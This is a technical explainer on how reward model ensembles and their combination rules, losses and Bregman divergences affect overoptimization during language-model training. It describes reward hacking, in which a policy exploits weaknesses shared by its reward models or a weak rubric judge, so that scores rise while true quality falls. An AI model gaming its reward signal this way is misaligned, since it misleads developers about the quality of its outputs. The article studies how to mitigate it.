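# Which loss functions make reward model ensembles safer against overoptimization

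## What is a reward model ensemble, and what is overoptimization?

A reward model is a neural network trained on human preferences to score a language model's responses. Developers use these scores in place of human ratings because people cannot rate every response a language model produces during training. A reward model ensemble uses several reward models to score the same response, then combines their scores into one with a formula called the combination rule.

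Training a language model against a single reward model pushes it towards responses that score highly, whether they are good or the reward model is wrong about them. With enough optimization, the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls, which researchers call overoptimization or reward hacking. Ensembles, which combine several reward models, are meant to reduce this problem. If the members make different mistakes, a response that one member overrates should score worse with the others.

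Averaging several models' predictions gives a squared error no larger than the models' average squared error. This classical theorem is about prediction, but reward models are also used to search for the responses with the highest predicted rewards. The case for ensembles depends a good deal on whether the guarantee still holds for those responses, and whether it extends to other loss functions and to more cautious ways of combining predictions than averaging.

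### Learning a score from comparisons

Annotators see a prompt with two responses and pick the one they prefer. People often find this much easier than writing an ideal answer from scratch, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, point out. The reward model itself is usually a pretrained language model whose final layer the developers have replaced with one that outputs a single number. To connect that number to the annotators' choices they use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. For responses A and B with scores r(A) and r(B),

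P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives 88%. Training minimizes the Bradley-Terry log loss, which is the negative log of the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. If A leads by 2 points, the loss is 0.13 when the annotator chose A and 2.13 when the annotator chose B.

The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 10 points to a reward model's scores for every response to a prompt doesn't change its predictions, so the comparisons don't determine where zero lies. This hardly matters for a single model, but it does matter for some ensembles.

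### Optimizing a policy against the score

The policy is the language model whose responses developers select or train to score highly. The simplest way to optimize it is best-of-n sampling, which doesn't change its weights. The policy writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score.

Researchers measure how strongly a method optimizes by how far it moves the distribution of responses from the original one, usually using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If π₀(y) is the probability that the original policy gives to response y, and π(y) is its probability after optimization, then the KL divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and it is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

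The standard formula for the KL divergence between best-of-n and the original policy is log n − (n−1)/n, which follows from a short calculation if no two responses tie. Let u be the fraction of the original policy's responses that score below a given response. Best-of-n makes that response n·u^(n−1) times as likely as before, since the other n−1 samples must all score below it. The KL divergence is the average log of this ratio over the responses best-of-n selects, which equals log n plus (n−1) times the average of log u. For these responses, u is distributed as the highest of n uniform draws, so the average of log u is −1/n. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) note in *Helping or Herding?* that the formula is an upper bound for real language models, which can write the same response twice. It grows slowly with n, giving 1.8 nats for 16 samples, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10 for 60,000.

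Reinforcement learning changes the weights instead. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (for years mostly proximal policy optimization, PPO) adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Developers usually subtract a KL penalty, so that the policy maximizes

average score − τ · KL(π‖π₀),

where τ sets the strength of the penalty. Liu and colleagues give the exact solution: the ideal policy multiplies each response's original probability by exp(r/τ) and rescales. It follows that a response which the reward model overrates by 2τ ends up about 7.4 times as likely, relative to the others, as it would be with a correct score. The penalty limits how far the policy moves. It does not correct the scores, and it holds back justified changes along with unjustified ones.

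### Measuring overoptimization with a gold model

Paying people to judge responses at every level of optimization, to see when true quality falls, is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They used this gold reward model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, and trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized a policy against one small model at a time. Because the gold model can score any response cheaply, they could plot "true" quality against the amount of optimization.

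The gold score rose and then fell. The best-of-n curves fitted the form d(a − b·d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are constants that depend on the small reward model. Such a curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at d = a/b. The team chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it up to n = 60,000. Reinforcement learning gave a similar shape, with log d in place of the second d. Bigger reward models and more comparisons both helped.

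Gao and colleagues also tried the KL penalty, but at any given distance from the original policy, runs with the penalty had about the same gold score as runs without it. The penalty only made training settle earlier on the same curve, much as stopping early would have. They warned that this result could depend heavily on their training settings.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used the same method at a larger scale in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, up to 300,000 comparisons and best-of-n with n up to 8,192. They studied how much true gain M comparisons can yield when n is chosen as well as possible. This peak gain was very close to linear in √(log M) (R² of 0.992 for the smallest model with noiseless labels), though a line in log M fitted that model almost as well. Under either fit,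 the gain grows slowly with more data. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the data by 500 but raises √(log M) only from 2.5 to 3.6. Collecting more preferences is therefore a slow way to counter overoptimization, which is part of the appeal of using several models to get more out of the same data.

A gold model stands in for human judgment, but it is more consistent than human annotators, who often disagree with each other. To imitate this disagreement, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, flipped a quarter of the gold model's labels in some of their experiments. Aouad and colleagues also ran a noisy version, in which about a third of the labels changed. Even with this noise, the gold model and the small models are neural networks of the same general type, so they may share blind spots. A falling gold score is still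 good evidence of overoptimization, but a steady score is weaker evidence that people would be satisfied.

### Reward models in 2025 and 2026

Developers now use other sources of reward alongside reward models trained on human comparisons. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists three approaches: learning from human feedback, verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer, as in mathematics and coding, and rubric rewards, where a language model marks a response against written criteria. Developers also mix them. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in which combining verifiable rewards for closed problems with rubric rewards for open questions worked better than using either alone.

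Rewards based on checkable answers don't cover everything people want from a response. Liu and colleagues treat these verifiable rewards as a complement to human feedback, which they think is still necessary for qualities like tone and helpfulness. *C2* (2026) describes reward models as the source of the training signal in learning from human feedback, but notes that those that output only a score react to superficial features and generalize poorly to unfamiliar domains. Liu and colleagues suggest an ensemble as one practical remedy when policies exploit weaknesses like these.

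Overoptimization also occurs with rubrics. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), policies trained with a weak language-model judge earned more and more reward from that judge while their reward from a stronger panel of judges levelled off. This is the same pattern as in the gold-model experiments, with the panel in place of the gold model. Ensembles are used with rubrics too. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) has several frontier models mark each response, takes the median mark on every criterion, and trains a reward model to reproduce the result. Most of the theory and experiments concern older reward models, but the arithmetic of combining scores applies to any group of judges that produce numbers.

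### Six ways to combine the scores

Making an ensemble can take little compute. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models with the same data and settings, changing only the random seed, which sets the scoring layer's starting weights and the order of the training examples. Eisenstein and colleagues also built ensembles whose members were pretrained with different seeds, which takes far more compute.

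Below, r_i is the score that member i gives a response, m is the number of members, r̄ is their mean score, and s² is the variance of their scores (the sum of squared deviations from the mean, divided by m). The table lists the six combination rules that matter most here and applies each to the same response, which three members score 0, 2 and 4.

| Combination rule | Formula | Score for 0, 2, 4 |
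|---|---|---|
| Mean | r̄ | 2 |
| Median | the middle r_i | 2 |
| Minimum | the lowest r_i | 0 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | r̄ − s | 0.37 |
| Variance penalty (λ = 0.5) | r̄ − λs² | 0.67 |
| Entropic rule (β = 1) | −β log of the average of exp(−r_i/β) | 0.96 |

The deviations from the mean are −2, 0 and 2, so s² = 8/3 ≈ 2.67 and s ≈ 1.63, which gives the fourth and fifth rows. For the entropic rule, exp(0), exp(−2) and exp(−4) are 1, 0.135 and 0.018. Their average is 0.385, and the negative of its logarithm is 0.96. A smaller β makes the rule more cautious. The same response scores 0.11 at β = 0.1, close to the minimum, and 1.87 at β = 10, close to the mean.

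Coste and colleagues call taking the minimum "worst-case optimization" (WCO) and applying the variance penalty "uncertainty-weighted optimization" (UWO). They used λ = 0.5 for their main best-of-n results. A good λ depends on the scale of the scores, because variance grows with the square of that scale. With λ = 0.5, member scores of 0, 4 and 8 would give a variance-penalized score of −1.33, lower than any member's score.

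A second response gets a score of 1 from all three members, so every rule in the table gives it a 1. The mean and the median rank the first response higher, since they give it a 2, while the other four rules rank the second higher. Whether that caution is wise depends on why the members disagree about the first response. The score of 4 may be too high because the response exploits a flaw in that member, or the score of 0 may be too low for a good answer.

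The Bradley-Terry formula doesn't set a zero for the scores, which causes a problem for the minimum rule. Suppose the first member adds 10 to all its scores for this prompt, which changes none of its predictions about preferences. The disputed response now has scores of 10, 2 and 4, and the agreed one has 11, 1 and 1. Their minimums are 2 and 1, so the minimum rule now picks the disputed response. The gap between the mean scores is still 1. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the minimum and the median are meaningful only if the members share a zero. They therefore added a small term to the training loss that pushes the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

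### Three things "loss function" can mean

A loss function assigns a number to a mistake, and an ensemble can involve more than one such function. The first is the loss each member trains on. For reward models, this is usually the Bradley-Terry log loss, sometimes with added terms like the one just described. Changing this loss changes the members and possibly how much their errors differ.

A separate loss measures how well the finished ensemble performs. This could be the squared error between the combined score and the true quality of a response, q, or the log loss on comparisons that the members never saw. Someone who runs best-of-n may instead care about regret, which is the true quality of the best available response minus that of the response chosen. The classical result about averages concerns this kind of evaluation. It compares the ensemble with its members under a given measure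 of error, regardless of how the members were trained.

A combination rule can be the best choice under a particular loss. Suppose three members score a response 0, 1 and 5, and we want the single number closest to all three. If we measure closeness by squared distance, the best number is the mean, 2, with a total of 14 compared with 17 for the median. If we use absolute distance, the best number is the median, 1, with a total of 5 compared with 6 for the mean. Choosing the mean or the median is therefore a choice of loss, even if nobody wrote one down. It is less obvious which loss, if any, would make the minimum or the variance penalty the best choice.

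A team can easily use three different losses without noticing. It might train five ensemble members on log loss, evaluate them by squared error against a gold model, and then choose responses by the minimum rule. A proof about squared error applies only to the evaluation, and only if the team evaluated the mean of the members' scores. Which loss functions make an ensemble safer depends on which of these uses is meant, and the mathematics is most developed for the loss used for evaluation.

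## Why does an average of models beat the average model under convex losses?

Suppose an ensemble scores each response with the mean of its members' scores, r̄. Under squared error, an exact formula gives the benefit of averaging. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994) derived it in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, for networks that predict a number, but the algebra holds for any predictors:

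(r̄ − q)² = average of (r_i − q)² − average of (r_i − r̄)².

The left side is the ensemble's loss. The first term on the right is the average of the members' losses, and the second is the variance of their scores, which Krogh and Vedelsby called the ambiguity. A variance is never negative, so the ensemble's loss is at most the average of its members' losses, which is the average-member guarantee.

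### The identity for squared error

The proof splits each member's error into two parts, r_i − q = (r_i − r̄) + (r̄ − q). Squaring this gives

(r_i − q)² = (r_i − r̄)² + (r̄ − q)² + 2(r_i − r̄)(r̄ − q).

When we average over the members, the first term becomes the variance. The second stays the same because it is equal for every member, and the third disappears because deviations from a mean add up to zero. The average member's loss therefore equals the variance plus the ensemble's loss, which is the identity rearranged. Audhkhasi, Sethy and colleagues (2013) give the same proof for a weighted mean, whose weights are non-negative and sum to one, in *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity*.

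If three ensemble members give scores of 0, 2 and 4 to a response whose true quality is 1, their squared errors are 1, 1 and 9, which average 3.67. The mean score is 2, so the ensemble's squared error is 1. The difference, 2.67, is the variance of the three scores.

This result compares the ensemble with the average member, and the best member may do as well as the ensemble or better. Here two of the members also have a loss of 1, so the ensemble only ties with them. If the true quality were 0, the first member would be exactly right, while the ensemble would have a loss of 4 (6.67 − 2.67). Averaging is useful when we don't know which member is best for this response, since otherwise we would use that member alone.

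The proof applies to a single response and makes no assumption about probability or independence. Therefore, averaged over any set of responses, including those that best-of-n selected for their high scores, the squared error of the ensemble's mean is no larger than the members' average squared error. Both errors can still be very large. If every member overrates a response by 3 points, the variance of their scores is 0 and the ensemble's loss is 9, the same as each member's.

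Developers can compute the variance without knowing q, so they can measure it on unlabelled responses. Krogh and Vedelsby point out that the variance is a lower bound on the average member's loss, because the ensemble's loss can't be negative. Strong disagreement among reward models therefore proves that they are making large errors on average, but agreement doesn't prove that they are right. Krogh and Vedelsby used disagreement to choose training data for five networks learning a simple square-wave function. Starting from one example, they repeatedly added the input, out of 800 random ones, on which the networks disagreed most. The ensemble ended up with clearly lower error than one trained on randomly chosen examples.

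Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) remark in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* that people often wrongly cite this identity as the reason all ensembles work. It holds only for squared error with the arithmetic mean.

### Jensen's inequality and other convex losses

The inequality, unlike the exact formula, extends to many other losses. A loss is convex in the prediction if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. For any such loss L, Jensen's inequality gives

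L(r̄) ≤ average of L(r_i).

A convex loss curve never goes below its tangent line at r̄, so each member's loss is at least the line's height at r_i. (If the curve has a corner at r̄, any line that touches it there without crossing it will do.) Because the line is straight, its average height at the members' scores equals its height at their mean, which is L(r̄). The members' average loss is therefore at least L(r̄).

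In *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?*, Mattei and Garreau (2023) trace the link between convexity and the value of combining predictions to a 1961 paper by Mervyn Stone. Their list of convex losses includes absolute error, squared error and the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. For classification, it includes the log loss (or cross-entropy) and the Brier score, a squared error on probabilities. The Bradley-Terry log loss is also convex as a function of the difference between two scores.

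But with most of these losses, the size of the gain depends on the true answer. The table below gives the average member's loss minus the ensemble's loss for scores of 0, 2 and 4 and three possible values of q. The Huber loss here is half the squared error for errors up to 1, and the absolute error minus one half for larger errors.

| True quality q | Squared error | Absolute error | Huber loss |
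|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.67 − 1 = 2.67 | 1.67 − 1 = 0.67 | 1.17 − 0.5 = 0.67 |
| 2 | 2.67 − 0 = 2.67 | 1.33 − 0 = 1.33 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| −1 | 11.67 − 9 = 2.67 | 3 − 3 = 0 | 2.5 − 2.5 = 0 |

The members disagree by the same amount in every row, so the gain under squared error is always 2.67. In the last row, every member overrates the response, as can happen when a policy has found a weakness they share. Averaging then gains nothing under absolute error because the loss is linear over the range of the scores, so the guarantee holds only as an equality.

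Log loss behaves similarly when the ensemble averages probabilities. Suppose two models give an event probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, which average 0.7. If the event happens, the members' average loss is 0.40 and the ensemble's is 0.36. If it doesn't, the losses are 1.50 and 1.20, so the gain from averaging is about seven times as large. Wood and colleagues derive the general formula, in which the gain is the log of the ratio of the arithmetic mean to the geometric mean of the probabilities that the members gave to the true outcome. The arithmetic mean is never smaller than the geometric mean, so the gain is never negative, but calculating it requires knowing the outcome.

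An approximate version of the identity holds for smooth losses in general. Audhkhasi and colleagues prove that the ensemble's loss is at most the average member's loss, minus a disagreement term, plus a correction. The correction is half the members' average squared error, multiplied by the amount by which the loss's curvature varies over the range containing the scores and the truth. It is zero for squared error, which has constant curvature. For other losses, the approximation is good when the members are close to the truth but can be poor when several are far off, so it is least reliable for responses that several reward models badly overrate. For Bregman divergences, a family of losses, disagreement exactly equals the ensemble's gain over the average member when the combination rule suits the loss.

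### Does every extra member help?

Mattei and Garreau show that under a convex loss, removing a member at random never lowers the loss on average. Beating the average member doesn't by itself imply this, or that six models are better than five. Their proof uses the fact that the mean of m scores is also the mean of the m means you get by leaving out each score in turn. The result follows from applying Jensen's inequality to those means.

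With scores of 0, 2 and 4 and a true quality of 1, the three possible pairs have means of 1, 2 and 3, and squared errors of 0, 1 and 4. The average squared error is 3.67 for a single member, 1.67 for a pair and 1 for all three. The pair 0 and 2 has a lower error than the full ensemble, but choosing it requires knowing the true quality.

To turn this into a statement about adding members, Mattei and Garreau assume that the members are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint probability distribution. Reward models that differ only in their random seed meet this condition. With exchangeable members and a convex loss, the expected loss never rises as the ensemble grows. Marshall and Proschan proved a version of this theorem in 1965, in work unrelated to ensembles. The theorem needs some such condition. Suppose an ensemble has two members drawn independently from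 the same distribution. Adding a copy of the first gives that model's errors double weight, and the expected loss of the three is at least as high as that of the two.

For squared error and members that differ only by seed, a short calculation gives the size of the improvement. Let r∞ be the mean score that a response would get over all possible seeds, and σ² the variance between seeds. The expected loss of an ensemble of m members is

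(r∞ − q)² + σ²/m.

Five members remove 80% of the second term, and ten remove 90%. Adding members doesn't reduce the first term, which is the error that remains after averaging over seeds. If the training data cause models from every seed to score long answers too highly, a large ensemble will do so too, and more consistently than a small one.

### Nonconvex losses

Some losses flatten out for large errors so that one wild prediction can't dominate the total. These losses are convex near the truth and concave further away. Mattei and Garreau prove that the effect of adding members then depends on the value the ensemble's mean prediction approaches as it grows. For a smooth loss and independent members, the expected loss eventually falls with each new member if that value is close enough to the truth for the loss to be strictly convex there, and eventually rises if it is far enough away for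 the loss to be strictly concave.

Mattei and Garreau illustrated this with forecasts of films' audience scores on Rotten Tomatoes. About 450 people had guessed each film's score, out of 100, months before its release. Mattei and Garreau drew random crowds of 1 to 50 guesses and averaged them. For the three films they discuss, squared error fell steadily as the crowd grew. They also used two losses that become concave once the error exceeds 10 points. Both losses fell with crowd size for *Ghost in the Shell*, where the mean of all the guesses was within 10 points of the truth. Both rose for *John Wick 2* and *Beauty and the Beast*, where the mean was further off. When the overall mean is far from the truth, a small sample sometimes lands close by luck, and averaging more guesses makes this less likely.

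Classification accuracy follows the same pattern. Its loss is the non-convex 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Mattei and Garreau trained a small neural network on 1,548 images of skin lesions to distinguish melanomas from a benign growth. To make an ensemble, they ran the network many times with a different random half of the units in its final layers switched off (a technique called dropout) and averaged the outputs. On the 443 test images, the cross-entropy fell steadily as they added members, while accuracy showed no clear trend. They then split the images by whether a very large ensemble would classify them correctly. Accuracy rose with ensemble size on the images it would get right and fell on those it would get wrong, and the overall curve combined these two trends.

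Averaging models can lower log loss while raising 0-1 loss, so whether it helps depends on which loss matters to the user. For example, three models choosing between two answers might give the correct one probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1. Their average is 0.43, so the ensemble picks the wrong answer although two of its three members were right. Its 0-1 loss is 1, compared with an average of 1/3 for the members. But its log loss is 0.84, compared with an average of 1.11, because the ensemble is much less confident in the wrong answer than the third member was.

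### Majority voting

Voting fails in a similar way. If one of three members gives the right answer and the other two agree on a wrong one, the majority vote has an error of 1, while the members' average error is 2/3.

*When are ensembles really effective?* (Theisen, Kim and colleagues, 2023) gives a limit on how much worse a majority vote can do than its average member over many questions. The vote can only be wrong when at least half of the members are wrong, so its error rate is at most twice the average member's. This limit is tight even for accurate members. For example, if 50 of 101 models are perfect and the other 51 fail on the same tenth of the questions, the average error rate is 5.05%, but the vote is wrong 10% of the time.

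Theisen and colleagues rule such cases out with a condition they call competence. Let W be the fraction of members that are wrong on a question. For every t between 0 and 1/2, W must fall between t and 1/2 at least as often as it falls between 1/2 and 1 − t. Roughly, for every question on which a majority is wrong, there must be another on which a similarly large minority is wrong. Under this condition, the vote's error rate is no higher than the average member's. The condition nearly always held in their tests on image, text and tabular data. It failed slightly on two of seven language tasks, for an ensemble of 25 BERT models (an early type of language model) fine-tuned on each task.

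Those fine-tuned models also gained little from voting. Theisen and colleagues prove that, for a competent ensemble, the fraction of the average error that voting removes can't exceed the members' disagreement rate divided by their average error rate. For the BERT models, this ratio was below one on every task. Reward models are also large pretrained networks fine-tuned on comparatively little data, so a modest gain seems likelier for them too.

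The French mathematician Condorcet published his jury theorem in 1785. It assumes that each voter is right with the same probability p, above one half, and that their errors are independent. Adding voters two at a time, to keep the number odd, then makes the majority more reliable, and its probability of being right approaches 1. With p = 0.6, the majority is right 65% of the time with 3 voters, 68% with 5 and about 98% with 101. With p = 0.4, adding voters makes the majority less reliable, and with 101 voters it is right only about 2% of the time. An even number of voters can tie. At p = 0.6, adding a fourth voter to three leaves the success rate at 65% if a coin settles ties, and lowers it to 48% if a tie counts as a failure.

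The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains why Condorcet's two assumptions are hard to satisfy together. Voters who never communicate can still make the same mistakes because they have seen the same misleading evidence. Considering only cases with the same evidence makes the remaining errors independent, but then voters must be right more than half the time in each kind of case, and they usually aren't when the evidence is misleading. Reward models trained on the same comparisons have much the same problem. An ensemble can be right about most responses while most of its members are wrong about a particular kind, and optimization may find responses of that kind.

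Recent work with language models as judges shows both problems. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best three-member panel from five strong small models reached 89.61% accuracy by majority vote, only 0.06 points above the best single judge, because the judges shared most of their errors. In *STRIVE* (2026), judges had to match human assessments of plausibility on 30 hard items. One jury got 33% right, while its best member got 47%. Even that member was right less than half the time, so no member of the jury met Condorcet's condition. All 11 judge configurations in the study missed the same five items, so no way of counting their votes could have produced the right answer on those.

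## For which losses does disagreement measure the gain exactly?

Under squared error, the variance of the members' scores equals the ensemble's gain over its average member, whatever the true quality is. In the earlier examples, the gain under absolute error and log loss changed with the truth. This matters for reward models because developers can compute disagreement on any response but rarely know its true quality. Wood and colleagues proved that the exact result also holds for the other Bregman divergences, the family of losses that squared error belongs to, if the rule for combining scores suits the loss.

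### Bregman divergences

A Bregman divergence starts from a smooth, strictly convex function φ, whose graph curves upwards everywhere. To find the loss for a true value q and a prediction r, draw the tangent to the graph at r and follow it to q. The loss is the vertical gap there between the graph and the tangent:

D(q, r) = φ(q) − φ(r) − φ′(r)(q − r).

The graph lies above the tangent everywhere except at r, so the loss is zero for a correct prediction and positive for any other. With φ(r) = r², a prediction of 0.3 and a true value of 1, the graph has a height of 1 at the true value and the tangent at 0.3 has a height of 0.51. The gap is 0.49, which is (1 − 0.3)². The gap equals the squared difference for any two numbers, so squared error is a Bregman divergence. The table shows three others from Wood and colleagues, with the KL divergence written for a question with two possible answers.

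| Loss | D(q, r) | φ(r) | φ′(r) | Centroid combiner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | (q − r)² | r² | 2r | arithmetic mean |
| KL divergence | q ln(q/r) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − r)) | r ln r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r) | ln(r/(1 − r)) | normalised geometric mean |
| Poisson loss | q ln(q/r) − (q − r) | r ln r − r | ln r | geometric mean |
| Itakura-Saito loss | q/r − ln(q/r) − 1 | −ln r | −1/r | harmonic mean |

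When the true answer is yes or no (q is 1 or 0), the KL divergence equals the log loss. The Poisson and Itakura-Saito losses need positive numbers. Reward model scores can be negative and have no natural zero, so these two losses are unsuitable for raw scores, but they are useful for testing what the theorem requires.

Most Bregman divergences are asymmetric. Under Itakura-Saito loss, which depends only on the ratio of q to r, the loss is 0.43 for predicting 3 when the truth is 1, and 0.90 for predicting 1 when the truth is 3. A loss like this penalizes overestimates less than underestimates, even though best-of-n selects for overestimates.

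### The centroid combiner

The last column of the table gives the combination rule that suits each loss. Wood and colleagues call it the centroid combiner. It returns the point c that would give the members the lowest average loss if c were the truth, so it minimizes the average of D(c, r_i). Setting the derivative to zero gives

φ′(c) = average of φ′(r_i).

To combine the predictions, we apply φ′ to each one, take the ordinary average, and apply the inverse of φ′ to the result. For predictions of 3 and 30, this gives 16.5 under squared error, 9.5 under Poisson loss and 5.5 under Itakura-Saito loss.

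With this rule, the ambiguity decomposition has the same form as for squared error:

D(q, c) = average of D(q, r_i) − average of D(c, r_i).

The second term on the right is the ambiguity. It doesn't contain q, and it is never negative. The proof takes two lines. Writing out the definition and cancelling gives

D(q, r_i) − D(c, r_i) = φ(q) − φ(c) − φ′(r_i)(q − c).

On the right side, only φ′(r_i) differs between members, and its average is φ′(c). Averaging over members therefore gives φ(q) − φ(c) − φ′(c)(q − c), which is D(q, c).

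Only the centroid combiner can give a gain that is independent of the truth. Suppose a rule gives such a gain, and call its output c. If the truth is c, the ensemble's loss is zero, so the gain is the average of D(c, r_i). The gain must be the same for any other truth z, so the average of D(z, r_i) exceeds the average of D(c, r_i) by D(z, c), which is positive. So c minimizes the average, which makes the rule the centroid combiner. Heskes (2025) proves this for losses in general in *Bias-variance decompositions*. For squared error, the only such rule is therefore the arithmetic mean, and the identity does not hold for cautious rules like the minimum.

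A Bregman divergence has two means, which are easy to confuse. Pfau (2025), in *A Generalized Bias-Variance Decomposition for Bregman Divergences*, gives a short proof that covers both. (He first posted it in 2013 and describes the result as already known.) When the truth is uncertain, the prediction with the lowest expected loss is the ordinary mean of the possible truths, for every φ. The transformed mean above is instead the point closest to a set of varying predictions. An ensemble's members are predictions, so the transformed mean is the right centre for them. Swapping the two arguments of the loss swaps the means. For the reversed KL divergence, with the prediction first and the truth second, Heskes finds that the right centre is the arithmetic mean of the probabilities.

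### Combining probabilities of 0.7 and 0.97

Wood and colleagues illustrate the rule for KL divergence with two models that give an event probabilities of 0.7 and 0.97. In this case φ′ converts a probability r into its log-odds, ln(r/(1 − r)), so the two predictions become 0.847 and 3.476. Their average is 2.162, which converts back to a probability of 0.897 (the paper gives 0.896), compared with an arithmetic mean of 0.835.

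The name "normalised geometric mean" comes from another way to calculate the same number. The geometric mean of the two probabilities is 0.824 for the event and 0.095 for its absence. These add up to 0.919 rather than 1, so we normalise them by dividing each by 0.919, which gives 0.897 and 0.103. For a neural network, this is the same as averaging the logits, the raw outputs before the network converts them to probabilities. *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (Jeffares, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls this score averaging, to distinguish it from averaging probabilities.

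The log losses of the two kinds of ensemble are:

| Outcome | Average member | Averaged log-odds (0.897) | Averaged probabilities (0.835) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event happens | 0.194 | 0.109 | 0.180 |
| It does not happen | 2.355 | 2.271 | 1.802 |

Averaging the log-odds gains 0.085 in both rows. This is −ln(0.919), the negative log of the sum we divided by, so we can calculate it before knowing the outcome. Averaging the probabilities gains 0.013 if the event happens and 0.553 if it doesn't.

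The rule with the predictable gain isn't necessarily the better one. In this example, averaging the log-odds has the lower expected loss only if the event's true probability is above about 87%. It gives a more confident forecast, which increases the loss when both models are wrong. Wood and colleagues use the centroid combiner because it lets them measure disagreement independently of the true outcome. They don't claim that it performs better in practice, and they cite earlier work in which either mean could perform better.

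### Using a Bregman divergence with the wrong rule

With log loss, if the ensemble uses the arithmetic mean, disagreement no longer measures the gain exactly, but Jensen's inequality still guarantees that the ensemble's loss is no higher than its members' average loss. This guarantee may not hold for other Bregman divergences, because the definition requires φ to be convex but doesn't require the loss to be convex in r.

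Consider Itakura-Saito loss with a true value of 1 and predictions of 3 and 30. The members' losses are 0.43 and 2.43, an average of 1.43. The arithmetic mean of the predictions, 16.5, has a loss of 1/16.5 + ln 16.5 − 1 = 1.86, so this ensemble is worse than its average member. The harmonic mean, 5.45, has a loss of 0.88. The arithmetic mean does worse because the loss is convex only for predictions below twice the true value. Above that it is concave, so Jensen's inequality reverses when every member predicts more than twice the true value.

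A second true value shows what the harmonic mean does and doesn't offer.

| True value | Average member | Arithmetic mean (16.5) | Harmonic mean (5.45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.43 | 1.86 | 0.88 |
| 20 | 1.92 | 0.02 | 1.37 |

The harmonic mean gains 0.55 in both rows. When the truth is 20, the arithmetic mean gains far more because it happens to be close to 20. Under the theorem, the harmonic mean improves on the average member by a fixed amount, but another rule may do much better or much worse.

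Recent papers sometimes quote the result without its condition on the combination rule. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) combine language models' forecasts by arithmetic mean and evaluate them with a log score. They credit Wood and colleagues with showing that disagreement alone determines the size of the ensemble's advantage, "regardless of the choice of Bregman loss". Under arithmetic averaging, the ensemble's raw average beats the average member whenever the members disagree, but the size of the gain also depends on the outcome. Their main finding doesn't rely on the theorem. On 113 yes-or-no questions, they scored every permitted way of drawing five forecasts from five models. The best team lost the most points (about 1.7) when Grok 4 was removed, although Grok 4 ranked only third on its own.

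*Semi-Supervised Learning for Molecular Graphs via Ensemble Consensus* (2026) credits Wood and colleagues with the guarantee for any convex loss. The guarantee holds for the arithmetic mean, but it follows from Jensen's inequality. The Bregman theorem covers a different set of losses, including Itakura-Saito, which isn't convex in the prediction.

Veselý and Jitaru (2026), in *Do Mixture-of-Experts Routers Benefit from Ensembling?*, study systems in which small networks called routers decide how much weight each expert network gets. They match the rule for combining the experts' outputs to the loss, using the arithmetic mean for squared error and the normalised geometric mean for cross-entropy. They then derive a similar identity for several routers that holds if they average the routers' weights arithmetically, and warn that it generally fails with the geometric mean.

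Jeffares and colleagues also get an exact formula for any loss, by defining diversity as the average member's loss minus the ensemble's loss. This is useful for studying training, where the labels are known. But developers can't use it to measure how much averaging has helped on a new response, because calculating the diversity requires knowing the response's true quality.

### Why the theorem does not recommend maximum diversity

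The ambiguity decomposition describes one ensemble that already exists. To study how ensembles behave on average, Wood and colleagues combine it with a bias-variance decomposition, which describes what happens when a developer repeats training with new data or new seeds. In the Bregman version that Pfau proves, a single model's expected loss has three parts. Noise is the loss that remains even for the best possible prediction. Bias is the loss of the model's central prediction, which is the centroid over all possible training runs. Variance is the average divergence from that central prediction to the predictions of individual runs. For an ensemble with the centroid combiner, the result is

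expected loss = noise + average bias + average variance − diversity,

where diversity is the expected ambiguity.

For squared error and members that differ only by seed, these terms give the earlier formula, (r∞ − q)² + σ²/m. The bias is (r∞ − q)², the average variance is the between-seed variance σ², and the diversity of m members is σ²(1 − 1/m). Diversity can therefore cancel almost all the variance, but none of the bias. Wood and colleagues show that diversity can't exceed the average variance under any Bregman divergence when the members are of the same type. If the members come from different model families, their central predictions may differ, and then the ensemble's bias is lower than the average member's.

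Although diversity has a minus sign in front of it, increasing it lowers the expected loss only if bias and variance stay the same, as *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) also stresses. Suppose a developer adds independent random noise with variance v to each of m reward models. Diversity rises by v(1 − 1/m), but the average variance rises by v, so the expected loss rises by v/m.

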